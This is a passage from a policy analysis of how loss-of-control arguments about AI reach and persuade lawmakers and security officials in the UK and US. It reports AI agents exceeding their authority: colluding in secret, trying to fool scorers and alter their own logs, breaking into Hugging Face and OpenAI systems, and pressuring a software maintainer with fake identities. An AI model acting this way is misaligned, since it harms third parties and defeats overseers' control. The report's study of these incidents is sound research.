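In this example, China fears only American dominance, so MAIM's threat can work without any belief in loss of control. Fear that the Americans would lose control would make China readier to attack. If China saw a 10 percent chance of that, it would lose 25 points on average from a successful American bid for superintelligence, instead of 16. The table shows how sure China must be that the AI is improving itself before an attack becomes worthwhile. The middle row assumes that China would not mind an American superintelligence as long as the Americans could control it.

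| What China fears | Average loss if the project goes ahead | Cyberattack | Missile strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| American dominance | 16 | 25% | Never |
| Loss of control (10% risk) | 10.6 | 38% | Never |
| Both | 25 | 16% | 89% |

With these numbers, only a government that feared both loss of control and dominance would launch missiles. Fear of loss of control would therefore make the threat more credible, but also make a mistaken attack more likely. If China put the risk of loss of control at about 15 percent, that fear alone would be as strong a motive as fear of dominance alone.

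Fear of a rival's dominance and fear of losing control of AI also lead to different kinds of sabotage. A government worried only about dominance wants to close the gap with its rival. In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM argues that stealing a rival's AI model is a type of maiming attack because it reduces the gap. But the theft would leave two countries, instead of one, with a system that might escape control. A government worried about loss of control would want to stop the dangerous work everywhere, including in its own laboratories.

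Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough about superintelligence to attack American projects, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI in return for an American slowdown. That is plausible if Chinese leaders fear superintelligence itself, but if they fear only an American one, they might use the slowdown to catch up and then try to win the race. The regime could therefore begin with officials who fear only a rival's superintelligence, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want it to lead to slow development under joint supervision. Officials who saw no danger in their own superintelligence would have little reason to stay once they thought they could get away with leaving.

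## How do advocates put the case to officials, and what evidence do they show?

A government will slow its own AI project for safety only if someone convinces its officials that this project, and not just a rival's, is dangerous. Most officials know little about AI and have little time to study it, so researchers and campaigners try to reach them through private meetings, short booklets and testimony. Since July 2026 they have been able to cite real incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked computers that nobody had told them to attack.

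### Who briefs whom

On September 18, 2025, about 80 people met in the US Capitol to discuss what AGI might mean for national security. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, ran the forum with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI and also provided funding. Participants included two Democratic members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, and experts from RAND and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The only detailed account, FAS's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), leaves out who said what because the participants had agreed not to quote each other by name, so it doesn't show what Foster or Lieu thought of the argument. In May 2026, FAS published an eight-page follow-up briefing booklet for policymakers.

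ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, meets British lawmakers individually and asks them to take a public position. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. Lawmakers attended 126 of them, and the other 14 were for staff only. About three-quarters of the sample came from the two houses of Parliament, and the rest from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

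Few of these people had thought much about superintelligence. García Martínez estimated in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that 80 to 85 percent of lawmakers were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. One staff member thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes".

On September 30, 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a small nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, testified publicly before a Senate homeland security subcommittee. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) gives the text of his five-minute statement. Earlier that month, Senator Bernie Sanders had planned an hour-long private briefing for senators of both parties, with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the speakers, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

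### Putting loss of control into security language

Security officials are used to thinking about enemies, weapons and attacks, and an AI system that escapes its makers doesn't fit easily into those categories. At the Capitol forum, participants discussed this threat alongside biological weapons, military research and shifts in the balance of power. They explained that a system working for long periods with little supervision might deceive people or resist shutdown, and that its operators might not notice in time. They also argued that because the government would not deploy an unreliable weapon, it should hold AI to a similar standard.

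Oliver Stephenson of FAS came closer to the loss-of-control argument in a background paper for the participants, where he noted the warning that AGI might escape human control and create dangers "regardless of who deploys them". But the forum didn't use this as a reason against racing. Its panelists were skeptical of a Manhattan Project for AI because AI research is largely open, global and private, which would make a centralized government program infeasible and perhaps counterproductive. Someone could accept that reasoning and still want American companies to reach superintelligence first.

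The Federation of American Scientists' booklet *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* uses a method from security analysis that treats risk as a combination of threat, vulnerability and consequence. In its worked example, hacking, the threat is a criminal or government that uses AI to plan attacks faster, the vulnerability is a society's dependence on badly protected computers, and the consequence is damage that spreads from one system to the next.

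This works well for misuse but less well for loss of control. Under "threat", officials are supposed to examine the intentions and abilities of actors ranging from governments to terrorist groups. An escaped AI system is neither, so an official would have to work out where it belongs. The booklet also presents superintelligence as one of three views of AI, the others being that AI is mostly hype and that it is a powerful but normal technology. That is a fair way to brief a divided audience, but it also lets a skeptical official choose another view and stop worrying.

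Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND gave officials a similar list in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), which included AI systems with agency of their own. Another problem on the list, the prospect of a "wonder weapon", is a reason to race. Miles Brundage and Grace Werner took a more political approach that year in *America First Meets Safety First*, arguing that a deal with China on AI could serve President Trump's own goals.

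### A threat to the nation or to humanity?

ControlAI's British campaign statement warns of both extinction and harm to national security. It notes that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It also says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and asks for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. Parliamentary staff and MPs who saw the statement early on warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but ControlAI kept the word.

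The statement is easier to sign than it looks, because a lawmaker can acknowledge that experts have warned about extinction without agreeing with them. The sentence about security makes a stronger claim, but it doesn't mention loss of control, so someone who fears only a hostile country's superintelligence could also agree with it.

In meetings with lawmakers, García Martínez starts by showing them who signed the 2023 warning about extinction, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If lawmakers suspect those executives of promoting their own products, García Martínez tells them that independent scientists have said the same thing, and that some company employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out. García Martínez then explains that engineers don't program an AI system's behavior line by line, and describes experiments in which AI models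 schemed against their developers.

Kokotajlo's statement to the Senate contained neither the phrase "national security" nor the word "China". He described a race between Anthropic and OpenAI, which he said were trying to reach superintelligence by automating AI research. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reported that several senators worried China would not slow down if the United States did. The loss-of-control argument offers one answer to this worry. Kokotajlo warned of disaster, but he did not present the danger to the senators as a matter of national self-interest.

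### Nuclear weapons, bridges and rogue AI

The 2023 warning compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The nuclear comparison suits a danger to whole countries, but it can backfire because the Manhattan Project is the most famous example of a technological race that the United States won. The USCC used it to call for another race. The Federation of American Scientists instead stresses the differences in its booklet. Governments developed nuclear weapons and only a few actors controlled them, whereas private companies lead AI development, and AI has many uses and spreads quickly.

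García Martínez often prefers to talk about bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that these products are safe before the public uses them. This is a good argument for regulation, and lawmakers need no technical knowledge to repeat it to constituents. It works less well for explaining that a superintelligence, unlike a badly designed bridge, could resist engineers' attempts to fix it.

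The Senate hearing, titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", treated AI more like an enemy (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Rogue AI*, 2026). Officials know how to respond to attackers, so the title makes the danger feel familiar. But it could also lead them to strengthen the country's cyber defenses while companies build more powerful systems as quickly as before.

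It also makes loss of control easy to confuse with misuse. Kurt Gaudette of the cybersecurity company Dragos told the same hearing about an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system had directed the attacker toward the network that runs the utility's equipment and tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. The AI was helping its user, so better control by its operator would not have protected the utility.

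### What advocates ask for

The requests differ more than the warnings do.

| Briefing | Main requests | Would they slow development? |
|---|---|---|
| FAS forum | Better definitions and tests, war games, incident reports from companies, a government coordination center | No |
| FAS booklet | More government expertise, early-warning indicators, tighter rules for the riskiest systems, stronger defenses | Perhaps, depending on the rules |
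| ControlAI | Binding regulation, and later a prohibition on superintelligence for the foreseeable future | Yes, if governments enforced the prohibition |
| Kokotajlo | More openness from AI companies and less computing power for AI research | Yes |

The forum's organizers chose "no-regrets" actions, which would be useful whether or not AGI arrived soon. The coordination center, for example, would combine intelligence and planning from different agencies, partly on the model of the National Counterterrorism Center. A government could take all of these actions without slowing its race to build AGI.

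Kokotajlo asked for much more. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested cutting this to something like 10 percent. The companies could use the rest for safety research and serving customers. He wanted the US government to intervene because the companies' leaders had agreed on the need to slow down but had not yet meaningfully done so.

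### The attack on Hugging Face

Kokotajlo's main evidence was an incident that had taken place less than three months earlier. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code, or "flag". OpenAI intended to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other. Its own account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), appeared on the same day as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside investigation by a nonprofit that evaluates AI. Together they describe the following events:

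1. On July 8 an agent that was stuck on its task left a message on a server the agents used for installing software. Other agents found it. By July 13 about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.
2. The agents worked out how to produce the flags without doing the required hacking. They believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so they looked for ways to fool it or alter their own records.
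3. On July 11 agents began breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mostly to learn more about the scorer. About 700 agents took part. They used passwords and keys that people had left exposed online, along with previously unknown software flaws, and ran commands on dozens of servers.
4. Between July 13 and July 19 agents also broke into OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert on July 19 finally led OpenAI to investigate and start shutting down the tests.

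The effort was pointless because OpenAI's scorer never checked how the agents obtained the flags. Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task. One reasoned that it "should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused, but another told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. Platformer noted that METR's search of the records found only three to six cases in which agents briefly considered alerting a human.

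OpenAI traced the behavior partly to its own tests and training. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that none of its models had solved, and these accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Training had also rewarded some complex forms of cheating. OpenAI was running the agents with weaker safeguards than it uses for its public products because it wanted to find out what the agents could do.

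METR's investigation was limited. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They examined about 1,300 agent records, mostly from July 7 to July 13, so they did not investigate the later break-in at OpenAI. They also did not study how the behavior arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse. Kokotajlo compared their position to investigating one death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs. Because the records were so long, the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had taken part in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

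### The British test and other incidents

That same summer the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found unexpected behavior in its own hacking tests. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy research group, summarizes the AI Security Institute's August 4 report. Agents took 17 unsanctioned actions, 15 by an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure the person in charge, who noticed and refused the code.

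The British institute found no evidence of resulting harm. It considered the behavior the first clear case of risks from autonomy and deception appearing in the real world without specific prompting. But it had allowed the agents to use the internet and had deliberately disabled filters that normally block hacking. How often such behavior happens can't be calculated from the 17 actions alone, because it depends on how many opportunities the agents had.

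Anthropic gave a better idea of frequency when it reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems in six of them, or about one in 23,500. In those six runs, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In one of them, Claude reasoned that its plan would be a real attack if it was on the real internet, but decided that the environment was staged and carried on. This looks more like a bad mistake than a rebellion, although the difference may not matter to the organizations it attacked.

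IST also shows how briefers can describe such events in terms intelligence officers use. It uses a method called "indications and warning", which compares observed events with a list of danger signs agreed in advance, and rates the result on a scale up to Level 5. IST rated these incidents Level 2 because they involved several danger signs and had spread from tests to working systems. Officials can use such a scale to follow a trend without deciding whether superintelligence is coming. The rating still depends on judgment, since the agents were being tested when they reached those systems.

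### From today's agents to superintelligence

Before the summer of 2026, briefers relied mostly on expert opinion and laboratory experiments. They can now show that AI agents have escaped a test environment, worked together against their instructions and tried to hide it, and that a leading developer failed to notice for more than a week. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen an agent using an earlier message board, but the leaders who handled a security problem in early July did not know how significant this was.

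The break-in at OpenAI is especially relevant to the loss-of-control argument because the builder became one of the victims. A government running similar agents on its own networks might have lost control of some of its computers. But Hugging Face had nothing to do with building the agents, so the incident also supports the view that everyone shares the danger.

None of the incidents shows that people would lose control of a superintelligence. IST concluded that the agents were focused on completing their tasks, or appearing to, and not pursuing any broader goal. OpenAI found that the "swarm" was not very coherent, with agents ignoring each other's requests and interfering with each other's work. OpenAI stopped the tests and locked away the main model. A superintelligence that could prevent this would be much more dangerous.

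The incidents are also weak evidence that racing makes loss of control more likely. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests by July 8, three days after opening a security investigation and before it understood what the agents had been doing. That was hasty in hindsight, but OpenAI has not said that competition was the reason.

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", as did Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research at the Senate hearing. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last one people get. The phrase implies that something worse will follow. Kokotajlo gave three reasons to expect this: companies may soon run groups of agents hundreds of times larger, the agents' reasoning is becoming harder to read, and they increasingly recognize when someone is testing them. He put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end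 of 2028 at about 50 percent.

Briefers who skip these steps and describe the attack as loss of control to a superintelligence take a risk. Stix and colleagues warn that using the term loosely could lead to "crying wolf" and make people more skeptical of the real danger. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), METR's president was more careful, saying that policymakers need reliable, factual information about what people have observed from AI systems.

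### Do officials find the case persuasive?

The best numbers come from ControlAI and its allies. By May 2025 García Martínez had briefed more than 70 British lawmakers, and about one in three publicly supported the campaign. A year later lgonza and a co-author reported on the Effective Altruism Forum that 125 lawmakers had signed, about 9 percent of all UK lawmakers. They put the success rate at about 48.5 percent for meetings with lawmakers who had not already signed. They disclosed a conflict of interest, since they belong to a group that works with ControlAI and gave ControlAI the chance to comment on their draft.

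This is an impressive result for 16 months of work by about three full-time staff who started with no contacts in Parliament. Zero Hour, a British climate campaign, took about five and a half years to win the support of 246 lawmakers, even though its issue was much more familiar.

But the numbers don't indicate which argument worked, because every signer supported the same statement, which combines extinction, national security and regulation. ControlAI describes its supporters as lawmakers who recognize superintelligence as a national security threat, and Fortune (2026) described the campaign similarly, but some signers may have cared mainly about extinction or about regulating technology companies. The lawmakers who agreed to a meeting were also probably more open to the message than those who ignored the invitation.

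Many signers may have signed without a briefing. ControlAI had held just over 160 meetings by May 2026. Even if every meeting had been with a lawmaker who had not yet signed, a 48.5 percent success rate would have produced only about 80 signatures, so around 40 or more of the 125 must have come another way. García Martínez reports that recruitment became easier after the first 40 or 50 signatures, when supporters began introducing their colleagues. Some later signers may have relied more on a colleague's judgment than on the arguments about superintelligence.

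A better test would give randomly chosen groups of lawmakers different versions of the briefing, one about national security and one about humanity, and later ask each group what policies it supported. ControlAI's polling with YouGov found that 87 percent of the British public wanted developers to prove that AI systems are safe before releasing them, but it didn't measure how officials respond to a security argument.

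There is even less evidence from the United States. In about nine months ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices, but lgonza and the co-author don't say how many changed their minds. The account of the Capitol forum reports broad agreement that advanced AI could threaten national security, but the organizers had chosen the topic and the guests.

In Britain, the support has at least led to proposals. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill against superintelligence that ControlAI had drafted, though bills of this type very rarely become law, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Sobel and other MPs also proposed giving ministers the power to shut down data centers or AI systems in an emergency. Public records show that ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters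 between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

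## Do members of the US Congress accept the argument?

Several members of Congress now say that people could lose control of AI, and at least one wants a worldwide pause on the most dangerous kinds. Many of their colleagues talk about AI mainly as a race that America must win. Some lawmakers express both views in the same speech, so the policies they favor for American AI are the best sign of how far they accept the loss-of-control argument.

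### A hearing on why America must lead

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue against building superintelligence in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They have collected warnings from politicians on the book's website, under the heading *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?* In the summer of 2025, one of these politicians asked whether a loss of control by any state, "including our own", could create an independent AI actor that the whole world would have to contend with.

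Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked the question on June 25, 2025, at a hearing titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead", held by the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. According to the official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), Tokuda first asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their systems, and only then included the United States. Calling an escaped system an "actor" puts it in a category that security officials already use.

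But Tokuda was asking a question, and she had so little time left that she requested written answers. The website also quotes her as calling superintelligence one of the largest existential threats, but she was summarizing testimony from a witness, Mark Beall. She had clearly reached the first level of acceptance and was considering the second.

In written testimony, Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official, offered the committee a way to take superintelligence seriously while still competing with China. He described two races. The first is for economic and military advantage, and he wanted America to win it. The second is the race to superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time". For that one he proposed classified tests of the risk of losing control, and narrow talks with China if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent. But both races depend on the same chips and laboratories,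 so the "deregulation and acceleration" he asked for to win the first would probably speed up the second as well.

The committee's senior Democrat at the time, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, opened with a clip from *The Matrix* and described "a rogue AI army" that had escaped human control. He warned that China was trying to dominate AGI. But he also said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until people knew it was safe, and he was drafting an AGI Safety Act to require AGI to follow human values and the law. This puts him at the second level, because he saw a danger in American systems too. A rule about release might come too late, however, because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face a year later did so during testing.

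Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, raised the possibility that AI would soon do its own research and solve problems in ways "that we can't control". He asked how America could harness this ability while keeping it from China, and where to draw the red line for China. Beall replied that the danger starts when an AI system can build its own successors. Moran agreed and added that America had to win the race. Moran had asked only about stopping China, but Beall's line would apply equally to an American laboratory.

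Another Republican, Zach Nunn of Iowa, called AI the Manhattan Project of his generation, according to Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed Moran's interest in automated research but complained of too much "obsession with 'beat China'".

### Ro Khanna and the Chinese companies

At the same hearing Ro Khanna, a Democrat who represents Silicon Valley, asked whether high-risk AI should require outside testing. He then said jobs were among his greatest concerns and did not mention losing control of AI. By September 2026 he was the committee's senior Democrat and was campaigning for a treaty to prevent that loss of control. It is hard to tell what changed his priorities, because much had happened in between, including the attack on Hugging Face and calls from AI companies to slow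 down.

Khanna began by asking three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, to join American laboratories in a commitment to "pace the frontier", which meant slowing the development of more advanced systems until safeguards could catch up. IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* (2026) reported that none had replied by his deadline of September 22. Their silence is weak evidence of how they see the danger, because Khanna has no authority over them and a Chinese company might get into trouble at home for making promises to an American politician. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, noted that the American companies calling for coordinated pacing had not formally paused their own work either.

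On September 23, the day before President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping at the White House, Khanna held an online hearing on a verifiable agreement between the two countries. *Press Releases* from the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP list loss of control and misalignment among the shared risks it was meant to address. That day, all 11 Democrats on the committee urged Trump to make AI a central topic of the meeting. But Khanna had convened the hearing himself, and the committee's Republican majority had not adopted his agenda.

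One witness, Miriam Vogel of the nonprofit EqualAI, described simulations in which ordinary uses of AI agents escalated into crises. She argued that good governance doesn't slow innovation (Revell 2026, *Effective AI governance doesn't slow innovation, AI expert tells House panel*). Politicians may find that reassuring, but it is somewhat at odds with a proposal to slow AI down.

Khanna wrote to the three companies again on September 29. "Neither the US nor China wins if humans lose control of this technology", he told them. He asked:

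- whether they were building AI that could improve itself, and how people would keep control of it;
- when they expected to develop AGI or superintelligence;
- whether they could disable a highly advanced system that had escaped control;
- how they tested models before release, including on computers cut off from outside networks;
- whether they would admit independent inspectors and help develop ways to verify a treaty.

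These are sensible questions for anyone planning a treaty, but the letters were unlikely to encourage cooperation. Khanna also accused the companies of involvement in human rights abuses, of supporting China's military and of illicitly using American models to train their own. He told them that each refusal strengthened the case for a binding treaty between the two governments.

Khanna also asked Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, for two formal assessments. The first would examine how well the United States could respond if people lost control of an advanced AI system. By requesting it, Khanna treated loss of control as a national emergency to prepare for, which meets the second level of acceptance. The second would examine how well Xi and the Chinese Communist Party understand catastrophic AI risks, including misalignment. Such understanding is part of the "common knowledge"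 that Abraham and colleagues say cooperation requires.

### Can a lawmaker support both a pause and a race?

Khanna reached the third level by proposing to stop some of the work. At a hearing the committee's Democrats held in early December, he repeated his five principles for a treaty. IANS's *Ro Khanna says US Congress must regulate, tax AI to protect jobs* (2026) lists them as a global pause on self-improving AI, a global pause on AGI, compulsory "kill switches", compulsory audits and strong verification. Khanna defined AGI as AI that exceeds human abilities, which is close to superintelligence.

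Yet he also called losing the AI race to China "an economic and national security nightmare". He warned that Chinese surveillance would become the global norm, and said that cyberattacks using Chinese models were a strong reason to stay ahead. He said the risks would be enormous "whether we win or we lose".

These positions are compatible if Khanna sees the race as an assurance game. In that case, his policy depends heavily on verifying that China is holding back too. He admitted that a comprehensive treaty would not come soon with Trump in the White House, so he suggested quicker steps. The first was to protect the internet from AI-enabled attacks, which are mainly a problem of misuse. He blamed Chinese models that anyone can download and that have few safeguards, and argued that a collapse of the internet would hurt China as much as America.

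Khanna's plans for American companies may go further. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reported in September that Khanna was planning a Human Control Over AI Act, which would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards existed and add criminal penalties. Unless Khanna made the ban conditional on a treaty, American companies would have to stop this work even if Chinese companies continued. He would then have to answer the objection that he was handing China the lead he considers vital.

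Khanna is an unusual member of the China committee. According to The Star's *TikTok-ban critic with ‘economic patriotism’ agenda to lead Democrats on House China* (2026), he was its only member to vote in 2024 for leaving TikTok under Chinese ownership, and he visited China the following year. His support for talks with Beijing therefore predates his campaign about losing control of AI. Krishnamoorthi is better evidence that concern about rogue AI has spread beyond the lawmakers who favor engagement with China, because he introduced a bill to keep Chinese AI out of the federal government on the same day he showed the clip from *The Matrix*.

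### Democrats who want talks with China

On September 18, 2026, Gregory Meeks, Ami Bera, Sara Jacobs and 26 other Democrats wrote to the secretaries of state and the treasury, asking for sustained talks with China about AI. Meeks is the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The signers wanted shared safety standards and red lines, a crisis channel for AI emergencies, steps to keep advanced AI from third parties, and more contact between researchers in the two countries.

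The signers wanted both governments to use a crisis channel to report "anomalous events", which could be very useful if a system escaped. But the specific dangers they list in the passage quoted in the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) are a deadly pathogen, a cyberattack on infrastructure and the destabilization of societies. They also cite a warning from Anthropic and OpenAI researchers that AI could endanger humanity without guardrails, but they don't mention losing control by name.

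The signers come close to the first level, and they describe the dangers as shared by both countries. None of their four main requests would necessarily slow American AI. A member who wanted to win the race to superintelligence could have signed the letter to make the race less dangerous. About one in seven House Democrats signed it, including Ted Lieu, who had attended the forum on AGI at the Capitol a year earlier.

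### Lawmakers who fear falling behind

In May 2026, Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, compared AI to fighter jets. He said America refuses to sell the F-35 to China because it wants to stay ahead, and that he looks at AI "in the exact same way" (The Star, *US House foreign affairs chair warns AI sales to China could make*, 2026). The comparison works well for chips and for AI that obeys its users, but it leaves out the possibility of losing control of the AI.

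The following month Mast compared AI to the spider that gave Spider-Man his powers. He told a Washington think tank that AI could create either a superhero or a supervillain, and that America was the superhero. *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, called AI a "moral race" at the same event. On this view, the danger depends only on which country has the power.

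Neither man necessarily rejects that argument, since they were there to discuss export controls. Mast complained that members who didn't understand AI couldn't understand its threats, according to the Office of Sen. Banks (2026). People who campaign about superintelligence make a similar complaint, but Mast was talking about the threat of American chips helping the Chinese military.

Committee hearings can be just as easy to misread. On June 11, 2026, senators from both parties called for stronger AI safeguards at a Senate Banking Committee hearing. The safeguards were mostly limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China (IANS, *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing*, 2026), and their main purpose was to protect America's lead. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that America could not afford to let China gain a technological edge.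 Banks says that no contest matters more for America's future than beating China in AI (Quaggin, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*, 2026).

The committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, was also worried about chip sales to China, although she sharply criticized the Trump administration's AI policies. Several Republicans gave the usual reason for not slowing down, warning that restricting American companies too much would help their Chinese competitors.

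Support for chip controls is weak evidence of whether a lawmaker accepts the loss-of-control argument. A lawmaker who fears only China wants to keep the chips from it, and one who fears losing control of superintelligence may want the same to gain time for safety.

In the spring of 2026, House appropriators proposed that the State Department report on China's progress toward AI that can do research and improve itself "without human intervention", and compare Chinese systems with American ones. The department would have 180 days after the spending bill became law, according to The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China’s AI capabilities* (2026). The report could show whether China was close to the ability that Hendrycks and colleagues would use as a red line, but it could also convince Congress that America must develop that ability first.

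### Republicans who worry about control

Fear of losing control exists in both parties. When a group of lawmakers met AI experts and industry leaders in April 2026, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked them whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction" as it went further into the AI race. Carrier Management (2026) also reported that another member, Eric Burlison, compared the technology to *Star Trek* and asked how congressional districts could attract AI companies.

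Crane connected the destruction to the race itself. Moran had accepted that AI might become hard to control but still wanted to win, while Crane was asking whether trying to win might be the mistake. But one question doesn't show that he would vote to slow American companies down.

In 2025 Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative from Georgia, opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, mainly because it would take power away from the states. She also refused to vote for "the development of skynet", the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Yudkowsky and Soares include that remark in their If Anyone Builds It collection.

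In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which contains the broad definition of loss of control that Stix and colleagues examined. The bill would bar companies from releasing the most advanced AI unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing program. The department would assess the chance of losing control, among other dangers, and propose ways to manage or prevent the development of superintelligence.

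This puts Hawley at the second level, and perhaps close to the third. Compulsory testing would make it harder to rush a product to market, but a company could still build more powerful systems in its own laboratory while it waited. Earlier in 2025, Hawley had proposed cutting off American cooperation with China on AI. He treats loss of control as a domestic danger that the government should test for, which doesn't require trusting China.

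### Party and committee

The table gives the highest level that each lawmaker's statements and proposals support. A question counts for less than a bill, and fear of Chinese AI alone doesn't count.

| Lawmaker | Party | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Ro Khanna | Democrat | 3: wants a global pause on AGI and self-improving AI |
| Raja Krishnamoorthi | Democrat | 2: would require American AGI to be safe before release |
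| Richard Blumenthal | Democrat | 2: would require tests for loss of control |
| Josh Hawley | Republican | 2: would require tests for loss of control |
| Jill Tokuda | Democrat | 1, perhaps 2: asked whether America could lose control |
| Eli Crane | Republican | 1, perhaps 2: asked whether the race could be self-destructive |
| Nathaniel Moran | Republican | 1: acknowledged the risk but wanted to win the race |
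| Brian Mast, Jim Banks | Republican | None: spoke of China gaining ground |

Democrats have gone further than Republicans on diplomacy. Only Democrats signed the letter from Meeks and colleagues, and the China committee's Democrats publicly urged Trump to discuss AI with Xi without their Republican colleagues. But the letter was addressed to a Republican administration, and members of the president's party may prefer to raise such matters in private. The two parties are closer on domestic testing, where Hawley and Blumenthal work together.

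A member's committee may shape their view of AI as much as their party does. The Senate Banking Committee oversees export controls, so its members discuss AI as something to keep from China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee deals with rival countries, and in January 2026 its Republican majority held a hearing called "Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party" (FDD testimony of the same title, 2026). A Senate homeland security subcommittee looks for threats inside the country, and it invited Daniel Kokotajlo to testify about rogue AI agents. The same senator might worry about China in one hearing and runaway software in another, without having to decide which danger should determine how fast the US develops AI.

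These lawmakers are also a small group among the 535 voting members of Congress, and they are unrepresentative because those who speak about superintelligence are probably the most interested in it. Congress as a whole has not reached the third level. By early December 2026 it had passed no law to slow the development of superintelligence, and Khanna's party could neither schedule votes nor negotiate a treaty.

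## Do the White House and US security agencies accept it?

President Trump could slow American AI more easily than any member of Congress, because he negotiates with Beijing and directs the agencies that would have to respond if a system escaped. In public, he and Vice President JD Vance have dismissed that danger. Some officials below them treat controlling AI as a serious problem but hope to solve it without slowing development.

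### The AI Action Plan

The White House set out its AI policy in July 2025 in "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan". The plan compares AI with the space race and calls on agencies to remove regulations that hold companies back. CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reproduces long extracts, with comments by the think tank's researchers.

The White House does admit that people have trouble controlling AI. It says the inner workings of the most advanced systems are "poorly understood", which makes AI hard to use in defense and other fields where lives are at stake. It therefore calls for research on understanding and controlling AI, so that the United States can use these systems "to their fullest potential". Wanting more control for this purpose doesn't mean that the White House is afraid of AI.

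The plan's list of national security risks covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological and other weapons, and new security vulnerabilities, but not losing control of AI. One reason the White House gives for testing American models is that the United States leads in AI, so the risks in its models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have. On this reasoning, a danger in an American model matters largely as a warning about foreign models.

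President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had gone further. It required companies to report safety tests of their most powerful models, and its definition of those models mentioned the ability to evade human control through deception. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and the Action Plan calls Biden's actions on AI "dangerous".

### Doubt that the danger is real

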